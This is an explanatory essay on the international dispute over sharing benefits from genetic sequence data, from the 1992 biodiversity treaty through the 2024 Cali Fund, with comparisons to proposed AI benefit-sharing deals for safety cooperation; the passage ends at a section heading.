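# The fight over sharing benefits from genetic sequence data, and its lessons for AI bargains

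## Genetic resources, sequence data and the idea of an AI bargain

A genetic resource is biological material that carries genes and has an actual or potential use. Examples include seeds, cuttings, animal semen, soil bacteria and DNA extracted from any of these. Plant breeders and drug companies have long collected such material abroad, usually without paying the country it came from. In 1992 governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity (the Convention), a treaty that gives each state sovereign rights over its genetic resources and calls for fair sharing of the benefits from their use. Under the resulting arrangement, known as access and benefit-sharing, a country allows someone to use its genetic resources and receives money, technology or other benefits in return.

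That exchange depended on users needing a physical sample. Once laboratories could read an organism's genes cheaply and publish them in open databases, a company could often work from the published data without a sample. Governments have argued since 2016 about whether such a company still owes anything. At a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they agreed on a common fund for companies to pay into, but two years later it was nearly empty. Some AI governance researchers have proposed a related bargain, in which the countries that lead in AI would share its gains with other states in return for cooperation on safety. The genetic dispute provides about thirty years of evidence on how such bargains work in practice.

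### Free collection and the 1992 exchange

Accounts of the grievance usually start with rubber. *Digitising biopiracy* (Nehring, 2022) recounts how Henry Wickham, under contract with the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew, collected around 70,000 rubber seeds in the Brazilian Amazon in 1876. Growers in Britain raised seedlings from the seeds and shipped them to Southeast Asia, and Brazil's monopoly collapsed. Its share of the world's rubber fell from 95% at the end of the nineteenth century to under 5% by the mid-1920s. Activists later called such cases "biopiracy", a term Nehring credits to the campaigner Pat Mooney.

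Later cases came from medicine. People in Madagascar had long used the rosy periwinkle to treat diabetes when the American drug company Eli Lilly became interested in it in the 1950s. Compounds from the plant became the cancer drugs vincristine and vinblastine, according to Synapse (2019), a campus newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco.

International policy at the time favoured the collectors. As late as 1983, the member states of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) declared in *Resolution 8/83* that plant genetic resources "are a heritage of mankind" and should therefore be available without restriction. But a breeding company could take a farmer's seed for nothing, develop a new variety from it and claim exclusive legal rights over the result. Poorer countries held most of the world's biological diversity but had little of the industry that could exploit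 it, so to them the arrangement looked like giving away the raw material and buying back the product. The quarrels of the 1970s and 1980s over who should control seed collections, and on what terms, became known as the seed wars.

The history is less one-sided than the word "biopiracy" implies. Nehring notes that poorer countries have since become net importers of improved varieties of food crops. Their own breeders and farmers could therefore be harmed if everyone starts restricting access. But the older story still shapes how negotiators see the issue, and it prevailed in 1992, when national sovereignty replaced common heritage.

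The Convention on Biological Diversity defines genetic resources as "genetic material of actual or potential value", and counts material as genetic if it contains "functional units of heredity", meaning genes, whether it comes from a plant, an animal, a microbe or another source. Both definitions depend on the word "material", which mattered in the later dispute over sequence data. The treaty does not cover human genes.

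Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity sets out the exchange. Each government decides who may have access to the genetic resources in its territory. Anyone who wants them needs that government's prior consent, unless it waives the requirement, and the two sides must agree on the terms. Governments also agree to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses, and not to impose restrictions that defeat the treaty's aims. Every member state must take measures aimed at giving the country that provided a resource a fair share of the resulting research findings and the gains from commercial use.

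These duties fall on states. Companies are not parties to the Convention, so they are bound only by national laws and the agreements they sign. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "with the aim of" also weaken the duties, and the United States, home to much of the world's biotechnology industry, never joined.

### A permit and a contract for one soil microbe

Article 15 left much of the procedure undefined. Governments tried voluntary guidelines in 2002, then adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010, which took effect in 2014. The Protocol's two main tools are prior informed consent, which in practice means a permit, and mutually agreed terms, which means a contract.

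Suppose a firm that makes enzymes for detergents believes a soil bacterium from around another country's hot springs could yield an enzyme that survives a hot wash. In the treaties' terms, the country is the provider and the firm is the user. The steps below follow the Protocol's text as printed in the British government's official edition, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Nagoya Protocol* (2025).

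The firm first asks the country's national focal point, an office that every member state must name, which authority can grant access. It then applies to that authority, explaining what it wants to collect and why. If an indigenous or local community has an established right to grant access to the resource, the country's law should also require that community's consent. The authority must give a clear written decision within a reasonable time. If it agrees, it issues a permit and notifies an international registry, the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, so that the firm can later show it obtained the microbe lawfully.

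The contract settles what the country gets. Its terms must be in writing, and they may cover patents, how disputes are settled, whether the firm can pass the microbe to anyone else, and what happens if the purpose changes. For example, a sample that a university took for basic research may turn out to have a market. The firm can pay royalties or fund research, and it can also provide training for local scientists, joint research or technology transfer.

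All of this depends on what the firm does with the soil. The Protocol covers "utilization", meaning research and development on the genetic or biochemical make-up of the resource. A gardener who buys the same soil to grow tomatoes needs no permit under the Protocol, even though the soil may well contain the same bacterium.

The arrangement is bilateral, with a separate contract between each provider and user, and it is slow. Muñoz-García, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write in *Navigating COP16's digital sequence information outcomes* that permits often take months and that the legal requirements remain unclear in some countries.

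The history of rapamycin, a drug from a soil microbe, shows what the rules were meant to change. In December 1964 a Canadian medical expedition landed on Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, where the microbiologist Georges Nogrady gathered more than 200 soil samples. One sample reached the drug company Ayerst Research Laboratories, whose scientists isolated a compound from a bacterium in it and named it rapamycin. The compound became a drug that helps prevent rejection of transplanted organs, and its derivatives now treat some cancers. Ted Powers, a biologist who built a career on rapamycin, writes in ZME Science's *The billion dollar drug discovered on Easter Island hides a troubling history* that it has earned billions of dollars and that the islanders have received no financial benefit. They had no permit or contract that gave them a claim to the money.

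A permit would perhaps have helped less than it seems. In UC Davis' *Revisiting a Medical Marvel*, an account of his work with the islanders, Powers concedes that "stolen" is not quite the right word, since the islanders did not know of the compound and made no use of the bacterium, which also lives in soils elsewhere. Someone could have found it there.

The same microbe can often be found in several countries, because dust, water and animals carry microbes across borders. *The microbial terroir* (Pascual, Tanner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of xantholysin A, a compound active against microbes and tumours that researchers have obtained from related bacteria in both Sri Lanka and Europe. A firm that dislikes one country's terms may be able to collect samples in another country that sets none. A provider's leverage therefore depends on what it can credibly withhold and how much the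 other side would lose without it. That leverage may be large for a plant that grows on a single island, but it can be close to nothing for a widespread soil bacterium, however well the permit office works.

### The same microbe as a file

Sequencing weakens that leverage further. A sequencing machine reads the order of the four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, along a strand of DNA and records it in a text file. Negotiators call such files digital sequence information (hereafter sequence data). The term began as a placeholder, and they have never formally defined it. Everyone takes it to include DNA and RNA sequences, but whether it also includes proteins and other molecular data is unsettled.

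Scientists who sequence an organism normally deposit the sequence in a public database. The three central ones are GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in Britain and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. They exchange records every day so each holds the same information, and according to *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration* they have done so for over thirty years. Their policy, first published in 2002, is free and unrestricted access to every record.

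*The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025* (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the archive's assembled and annotated collections hold 26 trillion units of sequence and that its website draws about 500,000 visitors a month. GenBank sends about 53 terabytes a month to automated programs, compared with about 1.3 terabytes in ordinary use, according to *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* (Raposo, Faggionato and colleagues, 2026).

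Suppose that some years earlier a university team sampled the same hot springs with a valid permit, sequenced the bacterium and put its genome in GenBank. The detergent firm searches the database for genes that resemble those of known heat-resistant enzymes and finds a promising one. It downloads the sequence, pays a supplier to make the DNA from it, inserts the DNA into a laboratory bacterium it already owns and starts producing the enzyme. Nobody from the firm has visited the country, applied for a permit or signed a contract with it.

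The university did sign a contract, but it binds the university, not the firm. The Protocol's permit rules apply to access to genetic resources, which the Convention defines as material, and the firm never received any material. Several governments have argued that the duty to share benefits extends further, a dispute that occupied them from 2016 to 2022. The country may never learn what happened. *CBD COP17* (John and Chandrashekar, 2026) reports a complaint from Third World Network, a Malaysia-based organisation that campaigns for developing countries, that the databases do not accept anonymous submissions but allow anonymous downloads.

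The detergent firm is hypothetical, but the route is common. Scientists in China were the first to sequence the virus that causes COVID-19, and Pascual and colleagues point out that the public sequence let researchers in other countries start designing vaccines for profit.

Many governments understandably regard all this as a loophole, but some facts count against that view. Muñoz-García and colleagues state that most of the sequences in the databases come from genetic resources that no country regulates, often because the country of origin grants free access. If the firm uses one of those sequences, it avoids no payment that anyone had asked for. The value of a sequence also depends on other sequences. The firm could recognise the useful gene only by comparing it with a great many others from around the world, so it is far from clear how much of the profit one country could claim.

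A provider country can also make it a condition of the permit that the researcher may not publish sequences, and some countries do. Raposo and colleagues observe that researchers then have to decide whether to work in that country at all. The clause protects only samples that nobody has yet sequenced and published. A country can refuse more soil to a firm that cheated it, but it cannot withdraw a sequence that three databases have already copied. Since 2024 the treaty's members have expected large companies that profit from sequence data to contribute to the Cali Fund, but downloading the data remains free and needs no permit.

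### Offering AI benefits for cooperation

In the AI version of the bargain, the scarce resource is instead compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run advanced AI. Compute is expensive, physical and concentrated in few hands. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies build. Because these systems could cause serious harm across borders, through misuse or loss of human control, researchers have proposed an AI safety regime, a set of shared international rules to limit those risks, with some way of checking that states comply.

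AI benefit sharing may give countries with no leading AI company a reason to accept such rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The benefits might be compute, access to AI systems, or a share of the profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends an AI safety treaty, suggests that distributing AI resources and technology could draw in states that are not at the forefront of development.

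There is also a case for sharing that involves no bargain. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did not directly help make it. Their grounds include human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and the shared history of knowledge on which every inventor draws. If they are right, a poor country's claim does not depend on having something to offer or withhold, as its position in a deal would. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws the same contrast in a footnote. Its example of a deal is the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes, admittedly crudely, as "payment for genetic resources".

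Deals over a technology can run in two directions, which are easily confused. In the genetic case, a supplier withholds something to obtain benefits. The country has a microbe that a firm wants, and its law requires the firm to get a permit. An AI counterpart would be a country that refuses to let developers use its citizens' data, or to host their data centres, until they offer something worthwhile. In the safety proposals, a technology leader offers benefits to obtain cooperation. The leader already has the valuable technology, and wants the other state to accept limits on what it builds or hosts and to allow checks on whether it complies.

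The two kinds of deal can fail in different ways. A supplier loses its position when the user finds a way to get around it, as the detergent firm did. A leader's offer can't be bypassed in this way, but it depends on the leader continuing to want what the other state can give. A leader acting only from self-interest has reason to pay a state with many chips and large data centres to sign a safety regime, but little reason to pay a state with few chips and no large data centres, which could do little to undermine it.

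A leader that shares benefits by providing access to an AI system over the internet can cut off that access if the other state breaks its promises. If it hands over a copy of the system, it cannot take that copy back, much like a country whose microbe's genetic sequence is in GenBank.

Some states could be in both kinds of deal at once. A country with cheap electricity might hold out for a better price before letting a foreign company build a data centre, while the company's home government offers the country access to advanced AI in exchange for admitting inspectors to that data centre.

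## The dispute over sequence data, 2016 to 2022

Governments first encountered the sequence question in discussions of synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. In 2015 an expert group under the Convention was studying the field. According to *Regulation of Synthetic Biology*, the group's list of possible harms included someone profiting from an organism's DNA information without sharing the benefits. By the time the Conference of the Parties (COP), the Convention's governing meeting, gathered in Cancún, Mexico, for COP13 in December 2016, a draft decision on synthetic biology had two passages on gene sequences in square brackets. Brackets in a UN draft mark wording that governments have not agreed on.

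### From Namibia's proposal to a recorded disagreement

In Cancún, Namibia proposed that the Conference declare a sequence, the "soft copy" of a genetic resource, equivalent to the physical sample, the "hard copy", so that both carried the same duty to share benefits. South Africa, Kenya, Brazil and Malaysia strongly backed the idea, according to Hammond (2016), in *Biodiversity Convention adopts plan for benefit sharing for genetic sequences*. The EU, Australia and others answered that they had not expected the subject and were not ready to negotiate it. Hammond, writing for Third World Network, which sided with Namibia, was impatient with this excuse. The dates support him, since the Convention's scientific advisory body had discussed sequences earlier that year and the bracketed passages were in the draft that delegates had come to negotiate.

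The Conference set up a process for considering sequence data but did not give Namibia and its allies a ruling. It gave the issue its own agenda item, invited written views, and ordered a fact-finding study and an expert group in time for COP14 two years later.

The experts met in Montreal in February 2018 and could not agree on whether sequence data counted as a genetic resource. In July the scientific advisory body forwarded draft decisions that were entirely in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, according to *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) secretariat's history of the talks. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) quoted one bracketed passage warning that sequence data "can facilitate misappropriation" if people used it to get round national access laws.

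At COP14 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018, governments adopted CBD decision 14/20, which noted "a divergence of views among Parties" about sharing benefits from sequence data and committed them to resolving it. They agreed, however, that a contract for a physical sample can cover benefits from sequence data that the user makes from that sample. They also commissioned four studies and a second expert group, and sent the results to the working group drafting the Convention's next global strategy, due for adoption at COP15. This seemingly procedural referral later gave the countries demanding payment most of their bargaining power.

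### What the treaty text covers

The legal dispute concerns how the definition of genetic resources, which uses the word "material", fits with the duty to share benefits in Article 15, paragraph 7. That duty covers benefits from the "utilization" of genetic resources, which under the Nagoya Protocol includes research on their genetic make-up.

On the narrow reading, the duty to share benefits applies only to genetic resources, which are physical things that contain genes. A text file of sequence data describes genes but does not contain them, so on this reading someone who works only from the file uses no genetic resource and owes nothing under the treaty. Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States told the secretariat in 2019 that sequence data fell outside the rules, as CBD's *Synthesis of Views and Information Related to Digital Sequence Information*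 (2020) records. Australia and the UK BioIndustry Association added that governments would have to renegotiate the treaty to cover it.

The ordinary meaning of "material" favours this reading, and so does the drafters' silence on sequences in 1992, when public sequence databases had existed since around 1980. But that silence is weak evidence, because the drafters may have overlooked the subject rather than decided to exclude it. *ABS and Digital Sequence Information* describes the instruments on access and benefit-sharing as having largely ignored the use of sequence data. Both camps also appeal to the negotiating record. The African Group maintains that it clearly shows an intention to cover genetic resources and the information they encode, while Australia, Canada and Switzerland maintain that negotiators understood that information was not covered.

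Under a strict version of the narrow reading, a firm could collect a soil sample under a permit, sequence a bacterium from it, throw the soil away and owe nothing for any enzyme it later made from the file. Few governments defended that result. Canada, the EU, Japan and Switzerland accepted that a provider country could set conditions on sequence data in the contract for the sample. After that, they could no longer argue that information fell outside the treaty's bargain, and their remaining objection was to binding people who had signed no contract.

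The broad reading holds that most genetic resources are valuable to a laboratory for the information they carry, and that sequencing is plainly research on genetic composition. The resulting benefits therefore count as benefits from utilization, whether the researcher works with a physical sample or with sequence data. Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Madagascar, South Africa and the African Union Commission, among others, took this general view.

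Akpoviri, Baharum and Zainol (2023), in *Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation*, defend this view more fully on legal grounds. They argue that courts allow the meaning of generic scientific terms in treaties to change as knowledge advances, and that "functional units of heredity" is such a term, since what counts as functional depends on what biologists have discovered. A stretch of DNA with no known function in 1992 may have a known function now. They add that a literal reading would allow new technology to defeat the treaty's purpose.

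Their argument works well for "functional" but less well for "material", a word whose meaning science has not changed. The argument from utilization is stronger, but it also weakens the further a user is from the original sample. It applies easily to the university that sequenced the hot-spring bacterium. It is harder to apply to the detergent firm that downloaded the sequence, because Article 15 requires sharing with the country providing the resource, on mutually agreed terms, and the firm agreed no terms with anyone.

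Treating a sequence as a genetic resource for all purposes would also hinder research, which many advocates of the idea did not want. If sequence files required prior consent as samples do, a biologist in Nairobi who compared a gene with related genes in the databases might need permission from dozens of governments. Brazil and Costa Rica instead proposed leaving basic research largely free and collecting payments from commercial use.

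A few countries had settled the question in their domestic rules. For CBD's *Fact-Finding Study on How Domestic Measures Address Benefit-Sharing* (2020), a team of legal scholars looked for such rules among all 196 members of the Convention, interviewing 44 people in 28 countries and receiving survey replies from 36 governments. They identified 16 countries whose measures covered sequence data, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Peru and South Africa, along with the Australian state of Queensland. Another 18 countries planned such measures. Sixteen countries out of 196 is weak evidence that states generally read the treaty broadly, though many of the others had no access law at all.

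The laws also differed in what they covered. Bhutan, Colombia, Kenya and Peru appeared to require consent for access to sequence data even when the user never accessed a physical sample. Brazil, India and Malawi asked for a share of the benefits from using sequence data but didn't separately control access to it. Namibia's delegates had wanted the whole Convention to treat sequence data as equivalent to physical samples. Its law mentioned gene sequences, but in practice Namibia attached conditions only when it granted access to a physical sample. No country reported receiving any money from the use of sequence data.

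### What each camp wanted to protect

African governments rejected the claim that open data is itself the benefit and that nothing more is due. They did not deny that open databases help science, but they argued in their submission that such general benefits could not replace payment or sovereignty where somebody was making a profit. Mexico warned that if commercial users could bypass the rules, the Convention's aim of fair sharing would be impossible to achieve. It also pointed out that most databases do not record how the depositor obtained the material. Third World Network cited a developer that had used Ebola virus sequence data to make a commercial vaccine without needing the virus sample, whose transfer agreement would have imposed benefit-sharing terms.

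Latin American governments had the most experience of trying to regulate sequence data. Colombia treats access to a sequence as access to the resource and can require official approval before a researcher publishes one with commercial potential. Costa Rica's authorities can block publication in some circumstances. Panama did not let researchers upload sequences from Panamanian organisms to GenBank. Brazil took a lighter approach, in which users declare their work in an online register and must pay only when a finished product earns money. By 2019 the register had received 449 declarations of work that used sequence data, 64 of which had commercial potential. None yet concerned a finished product, so Brazil could show that registration worked but not that the system raised revenue.

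India pressed the sovereignty claim hardest and could use patents to enforce it. In 2019 its patent office suspended an application over the unauthorised use of a sequence from an Indian strain of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*, Akpoviri and colleagues report. Although India could not stop anyone from downloading the sequence, it could refuse a patent in a large market. *Negotiations on Biodiversity* (Varshney and Chauhan, 2025), written for the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, defends India's demand that states keep sovereign rights over sequence data.

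Indigenous peoples' groups, represented at COP14 by the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, agreed with the African Group that the rules covered sequence data, but their interests differed from those of governments. A database entry may name a country, but it rarely shows which community looked after the plant or whether anyone asked its members for permission. A payment to the national treasury might not reach them.

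On the other side, the EU argued that countries cannot and should not require prior consent for access to sequence data, including data in public databases. Japan described open access as itself an important form of benefit-sharing that helped conservation, food security and health. Switzerland shared Japan's reading of the treaty and warned of conflicts with data protection, patents and trade secrets. These governments had a fair point about the non-monetary gains, since a researcher in a poor country can use the same GenBank data as one in Boston. But many submissions from all sides acknowledged that numerous countries lack the equipment and trained staff to make much use of the data, so open access benefits those who already have laboratories most.

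Industry bodies asked mainly for certainty. The International Chamber of Commerce and EuropaBio, a European trade association, wanted a narrow definition limited to the order of the units in naturally occurring DNA and RNA. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys in Britain cited a large biotechnology company that had dropped a planned research programme because it could not establish what the country of origin required. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but the fear is understandable, because a company may be able to budget for a known charge but not for an unexpected claim, which can destroy a product's value after ten years of development.

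Scientists who defended open data had a technical reason as well as a cultural one. Their work depends on comparing sequences, so each restriction on part of the collection makes the rest less useful. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genome research centre, conceded that companies might profit from free data without owing anything, but judged that restricting data exchange would do more harm. It expected researchers in poorer countries to suffer if access came to depend on separate agreements.

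### Who supplies the data and who uses it

Much of this argument rested on unchecked assumptions about the databases. For the CBD's *Combined Study on Digital Sequence Information in Public and Private Databases* (2020), a team led from Germany's Leibniz Institute DSMZ surveyed more than 1,600 biological databases. Of the 743 that held DNA or RNA sequences, 95% linked to or copied from the three central archives. In April 2019 GenBank held over 212 million entries containing 321 billion units of sequence, and the number of units had been doubling about every 18 months since 1982.

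Some of this data was not relevant to the Convention. Human sequences, which the treaty does not cover, made up 12% of entries. At least another 12% came from model organisms, laboratory strains that researchers have bred for decades and mostly obtained before the treaty existed.

Only 16% of all entries recorded a country of origin, and more than half of those came from the United States, China, Canada and Japan. The team estimated 10 to 15 million users, spread over every country, with the largest shares in the United States (23%) and China (15%). These numbers fit poorly with the usual picture, in which poor countries with species-rich forests supply data to rich countries with laboratories. *Myth-busting the provider-user relationship for digital sequence information* (2021), by Scholz and other researchers, tested that picture by comparing where the sequences in scientific publications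 came from with who was using them. It found heavy use of sequence data in low- and middle-income countries and rejected the simple division between providers and users.

These results weaken the claim that sequence data flows mainly from South to North, but they provide much less evidence about who profits from it. Scientific publications leave a public trace, but the companies that the team interviewed copied the archive and searched it on their own servers, which leaves none. Scientists in Brazil or India could use the data widely while most of the commercial profit went to a few firms in a few countries. A count of entries also does not measure their value, since one gene from a rare organism could be worth more to a firm than a million routine entries.

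The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Amber Hartman Scholz, a lead author of the 2020 database study, later became a leading advocate of open access through the DSI Scientific Network, a group of scientists who advise on the issue. Varshney and Chauhan object that this network receives money from the German, Norwegian and US governments. Norway and the EU also paid for the database study. These ties are a reason to treat the policy conclusions as those of one party to the dispute, but they don't make the counts wrong, and anyone can check those against the open archives.

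### Why governments stopped looking for each sequence's owner

A bilateral system for sequence data would have to connect a product to a sequence, the sequence to a sample, and the sample to a country and a permit. The 2020 study found that a few of those links were strong and most were weak.

Anyone can trace a sequence across databases and into the literature, because every entry receives a unique accession number that most life-science journals require authors to cite. It is much harder to trace a sequence back to the organism it came from. Only about 6% of entries pointed to a sample in a public collection such as a museum or botanical garden. In principle, a scientist could also link an entry to a permit through the certificate that the Nagoya Protocol's registry issues, but the team found no examples of this.

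Some of these gaps came from poor habits and could be fixed. In 44% of the entries without a country that the team checked, the accompanying scientific paper named one, but the depositor had not copied it across. Reporting was improving, and more than 40% of new entries in 2018 gave a country. In 2021 the central archives announced that they would require information on place and time for new submissions. Another gap came from patent applications, which supply about a fifth of GenBank's entries. These entries often duplicate existing sequences and carry no country, even when the application named one.

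Better labels would not have solved the other problems. Related organisms in different countries can carry identical sequences, so a sequence may not belong to any one country. Databases also split, combine and reprocess the data they receive. Once a company has copied the data to its own machines, outsiders cannot see which entries it consulted, and the team called tracing at that point nearly impossible. The team also considered blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant ledger that Panama was investigating for this purpose. Such a ledger could track only new sequences, and it would require a costly system cut off from the existing archives.

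The scale of use made case-by-case consent even less plausible. In *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information*, Scholz, Freitag and colleagues (2022) counted 34 million full or partial downloads of the central collection a year and reported that scientific publications using sequences cite an average of 44. If each sequence needed its own agreement, a single article could require 44 negotiations, some with governments that have no office to handle them. Researchers and firms would avoid sequences from countries with strict terms and choose those from countries with none, such as the United States and Germany. The countries that most wanted payment would then lose both users and income.

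The obvious alternative was a common pool, in which users pay on some general basis and a fund distributes the money by agreed criteria. Nobody then has to trace a product to a particular sequence, or an enzyme to the hot spring it came from. The idea had some basis in Article 10 of the Nagoya Protocol, under which governments are to consider a global multilateral mechanism for cases where they cannot grant or obtain prior consent.

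Scholz and colleagues proposed to "decouple" access from payment, leaving the databases open and collecting money elsewhere. Governments might put a small levy on sequencing chemicals, charge for products of biological origin, or contribute from development budgets. Poorer countries that had added more sequences to the archives would receive more of the proceeds. Klünker and Richter (2022), in *Digital Sequence Information between Benefit-Sharing and Open Data*, reached a similar view from EU law on publicly funded research data. They advised against sorting users into commercial and non-commercial at the point of access, when the person downloading a file often cannot know whether it will lead to a product. They favoured charging later, or outside the life cycle of the data.

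The pool offered provider countries general funding, but no say over who used their organisms' sequences and no reward when a particular microbe proved very profitable. A state that believes it owns its genetic information may reasonably regard the money as compensation for giving up that claim.

Governments accepted the practical argument at COP15, recognising in decision 15/9 (CBD, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, 2022) that "tracking and tracing of all digital sequence information" is not practical. The word "all" left room to trace some of it, and the argument has since reopened. A later CBD paper for the Convention's implementation body lists a database of "valuable" sequences, a permit-monitoring database and AI tools for following academic and private use. Ramakrishnan's *Developing countries call for peer review of flawed study on database accountability*, written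 for Third World Network in August 2026, describes a new dispute over how far databases should be accountable for their users.

### Tying sequence data to the biodiversity framework

The technical case for a pool did not explain why governments that had denied owing anything would agree to create one. To win their agreement, the countries demanding payment needed something to withhold. The sequences were already public, but these countries could still refuse to agree to the new global strategy.

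They did this through a procedural step taken in 2018, when decision 14/20 sent the sequence question to the group drafting the strategy. The same negotiators were therefore handling both. The pandemic delayed COP15 and moved much of the preparation online in 2021, before talks in person resumed in Geneva in March 2022. Scholz and colleagues, some of whom had attended the online sessions, reported that negotiators explicitly called benefit-sharing from sequence data a precondition for consensus on the strategy. In their words, it was a "make or break issue".

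The strategy became the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The best-known target is to conserve 30% of the world's land and waters. Much of the remaining biodiversity is in developing countries, so a framework without them would have achieved little. The Conference also decides matters of substance by consensus, so any large group of objectors had a good chance of blocking the framework. Governments that cared about the conservation targets therefore had a reason to compromise on sequence data, however they interpreted the word "material".

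The Conference adopted the framework and decision 15/9 at the same meeting in Montreal in December 2022. In *A turning point in global biodiversity governance?*, Rabitz, Beaudoin and colleagues (2025) describe the framework as an "extraordinarily broad package deal" and say the Convention's wide scope made it possible. The evidence that one was exchanged for the other is the shared drafting process, the declared precondition and the wording of decision 15/9, which creates the new sequence data mechanism "as part of" the framework. No clause in either text records such an exchange.

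Money probably made the exchange easier too. Developing countries wanted far more conservation finance, and decision 15/9 describes a solution on sequence data as a way of raising it. A European finance ministry may have preferred a fund that companies paid into to spending more from the national budget.

### What each side gave up in decision 15/9

In 2016 the EU declined to discuss the substance of the issue. Six years later, in decision 15/9, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and their allies gave up the claim that open access was a sufficient benefit. They agreed that the benefits from using sequence data, including monetary benefits, should be shared fairly and equitably, and that this would be done through a multilateral mechanism with a global fund.

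The African Group, India and the Latin American governments gave up trying to extend the permit system to every download. They accepted a common mechanism as the main way to share benefits, and agreed that any solution must be consistent with open access to data and must not hinder research. They also joined in encouraging scientists to deposit more sequences in public databases, with better information on where each came from.

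Governments kept their national laws. Decision 15/9 leaves existing rights and obligations under the Convention and the Protocol as they were, and is "without prejudice to national access and benefit-sharing measures". India could still refuse patents, and Panama could still forbid uploads. Governments also accepted that further analysis might identify exceptions to the multilateral approach. These terms made the compromise easier to accept but left in place the uncertainty that industry had complained about. A company might pay into the global fund and still face a claim from the country whose organism it had used. The decision lists the "interface" between national systems and the mechanism among the matters to settle later.

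Governments agreed that the money should support conservation and benefit Indigenous peoples and local communities in particular, and that the solution should take account of their rights, including those over traditional knowledge. But the decision did not guarantee them a share or set a rule for paying them directly.

Neither side conceded the legal point. Governments recorded their "divergent views" on whether sequence data falls within the Convention and kept the placeholder term without defining it. This was sensible diplomacy, since neither side could have accepted the other's reading and six years of argument had shown that few minds would change. However, governments had agreed that benefits "should" be shared without agreeing that the treaty already required it, so the new mechanism could not simply rely on Article 15 to make it binding. Any obligation on a company would have to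 come from elsewhere, most likely from national legislation.

The decision also postponed nearly all the questions that would determine whether the fund received money. An annex lists sixteen unresolved issues, including who would govern the fund, what would trigger a payment, who would contribute and how much geographical origin would affect the distribution. Governments set up a working group to prepare answers for COP16 in 2024 and scheduled a review of the mechanism's effectiveness for COP18.

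## The Cali Fund since 2024

Governments agreed in Montreal to create a global fund, but took two more years to settle who would pay into it. At COP16 in Cali, Colombia, they adopted CBD decision 16/2. The decision is dated 1 November 2024, but the session overran and governments formally adopted it at about 7:30 the next morning, according to *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024). By then India had secured late amendments to protect states' sovereign rights over their genetic resources.

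The decision created the Cali Fund, which asks companies that use sequence data to pay a small share of their profit or revenue. The fund opened in February 2025 and had received $7,085 by October 2026.

### Who should pay

Decision 16/2 covers only public sequence data whose publisher followed any applicable national law. If a contract from the time of sampling governs the data, the Cali mechanism applies only if that contract allowed free publication. Data covered by another benefit-sharing treaty, such as the one on crop seeds, is excluded from the mechanism unless that treaty's members choose to use it.

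In the hot-spring example, if the university's permit allowed it to publish the bacterium's genome, the sequence falls under the mechanism, and the detergent firm that downloads it should pay into the common fund. If the permit forbade publication and the university published anyway, the sequence falls outside the mechanism, and the country keeps whatever claim its own law gives it. The firm may have no way of knowing which case applies, because the two database entries could look identical.

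Governments also gave an indicative list of the sectors they had in mind: drugs, food and health supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment and supplies, and technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". A company that sells predictions from a model trained on genomes could be expected to pay, just as a drug maker would. A company in one of these sectors is exempt if it does not use sequence data "directly or indirectly", but governments have not defined those words. If a cosmetics company buys an ingredient from a supplier that found the relevant gene in GenBank, that is indirect use on an ordinary reading, though the cosmetics company may not know about GenBank.

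The last test is size. A company counts as large if its averages over the previous three years exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A young biotechnology company with $100 million of investors' money and no sales exceeds only the first, so governments don't expect it to contribute. Large companies should pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue "as an indicative rate".

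Public databases, universities and public research bodies are not expected to pay. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors genetically modified organisms, points out in *The Cali Fund one year on* that public institutions also use sequence data and license the resulting patents to industry. The criticism is fair, but the exemption probably affects little money, because a large company that licenses such a patent and sells the product should itself pay. The exemption therefore mainly spares the universities' royalty income.

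### What the rates would raise

Suppose the detergent firm has revenue of 2 billion dollars and profit of 300 million. It would owe 2 million dollars at 0.1% of revenue, or 3 million at 1% of profit. Decision 16/2 does not specify who chooses between the two. CBD's *Guide for Parties*, an introduction by the Convention's staff that has no official standing, leaves the choice to the company, which would presumably pay the 2 million.

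The two rates produce the same payment when profit is exactly 10% of revenue. A company with a higher margin, as many drug makers have, pays less at the revenue rate, and one with a lower margin pays less at the profit rate. A company that made a loss could choose the profit rate and pay nothing. If companies can choose freely, the fund receives the smaller of the two amounts. A company with sales of 50 million dollars and profit of 5 million, exactly at two of the thresholds, would pay 50,000 dollars either way.

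For the detergent firm, 2 million dollars is about two-thirds of 1% of its profit. At rates this low, the fund can raise much money only if very many companies pay. To collect 150 million dollars in a year, a sum that became important at COP17, it would need contributions from companies with combined sales of at least 150 billion dollars, equivalent to 75 firms the size of the detergent maker. To collect a billion dollars a year, it would need companies with combined sales of a trillion dollars.

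### Where the money would go

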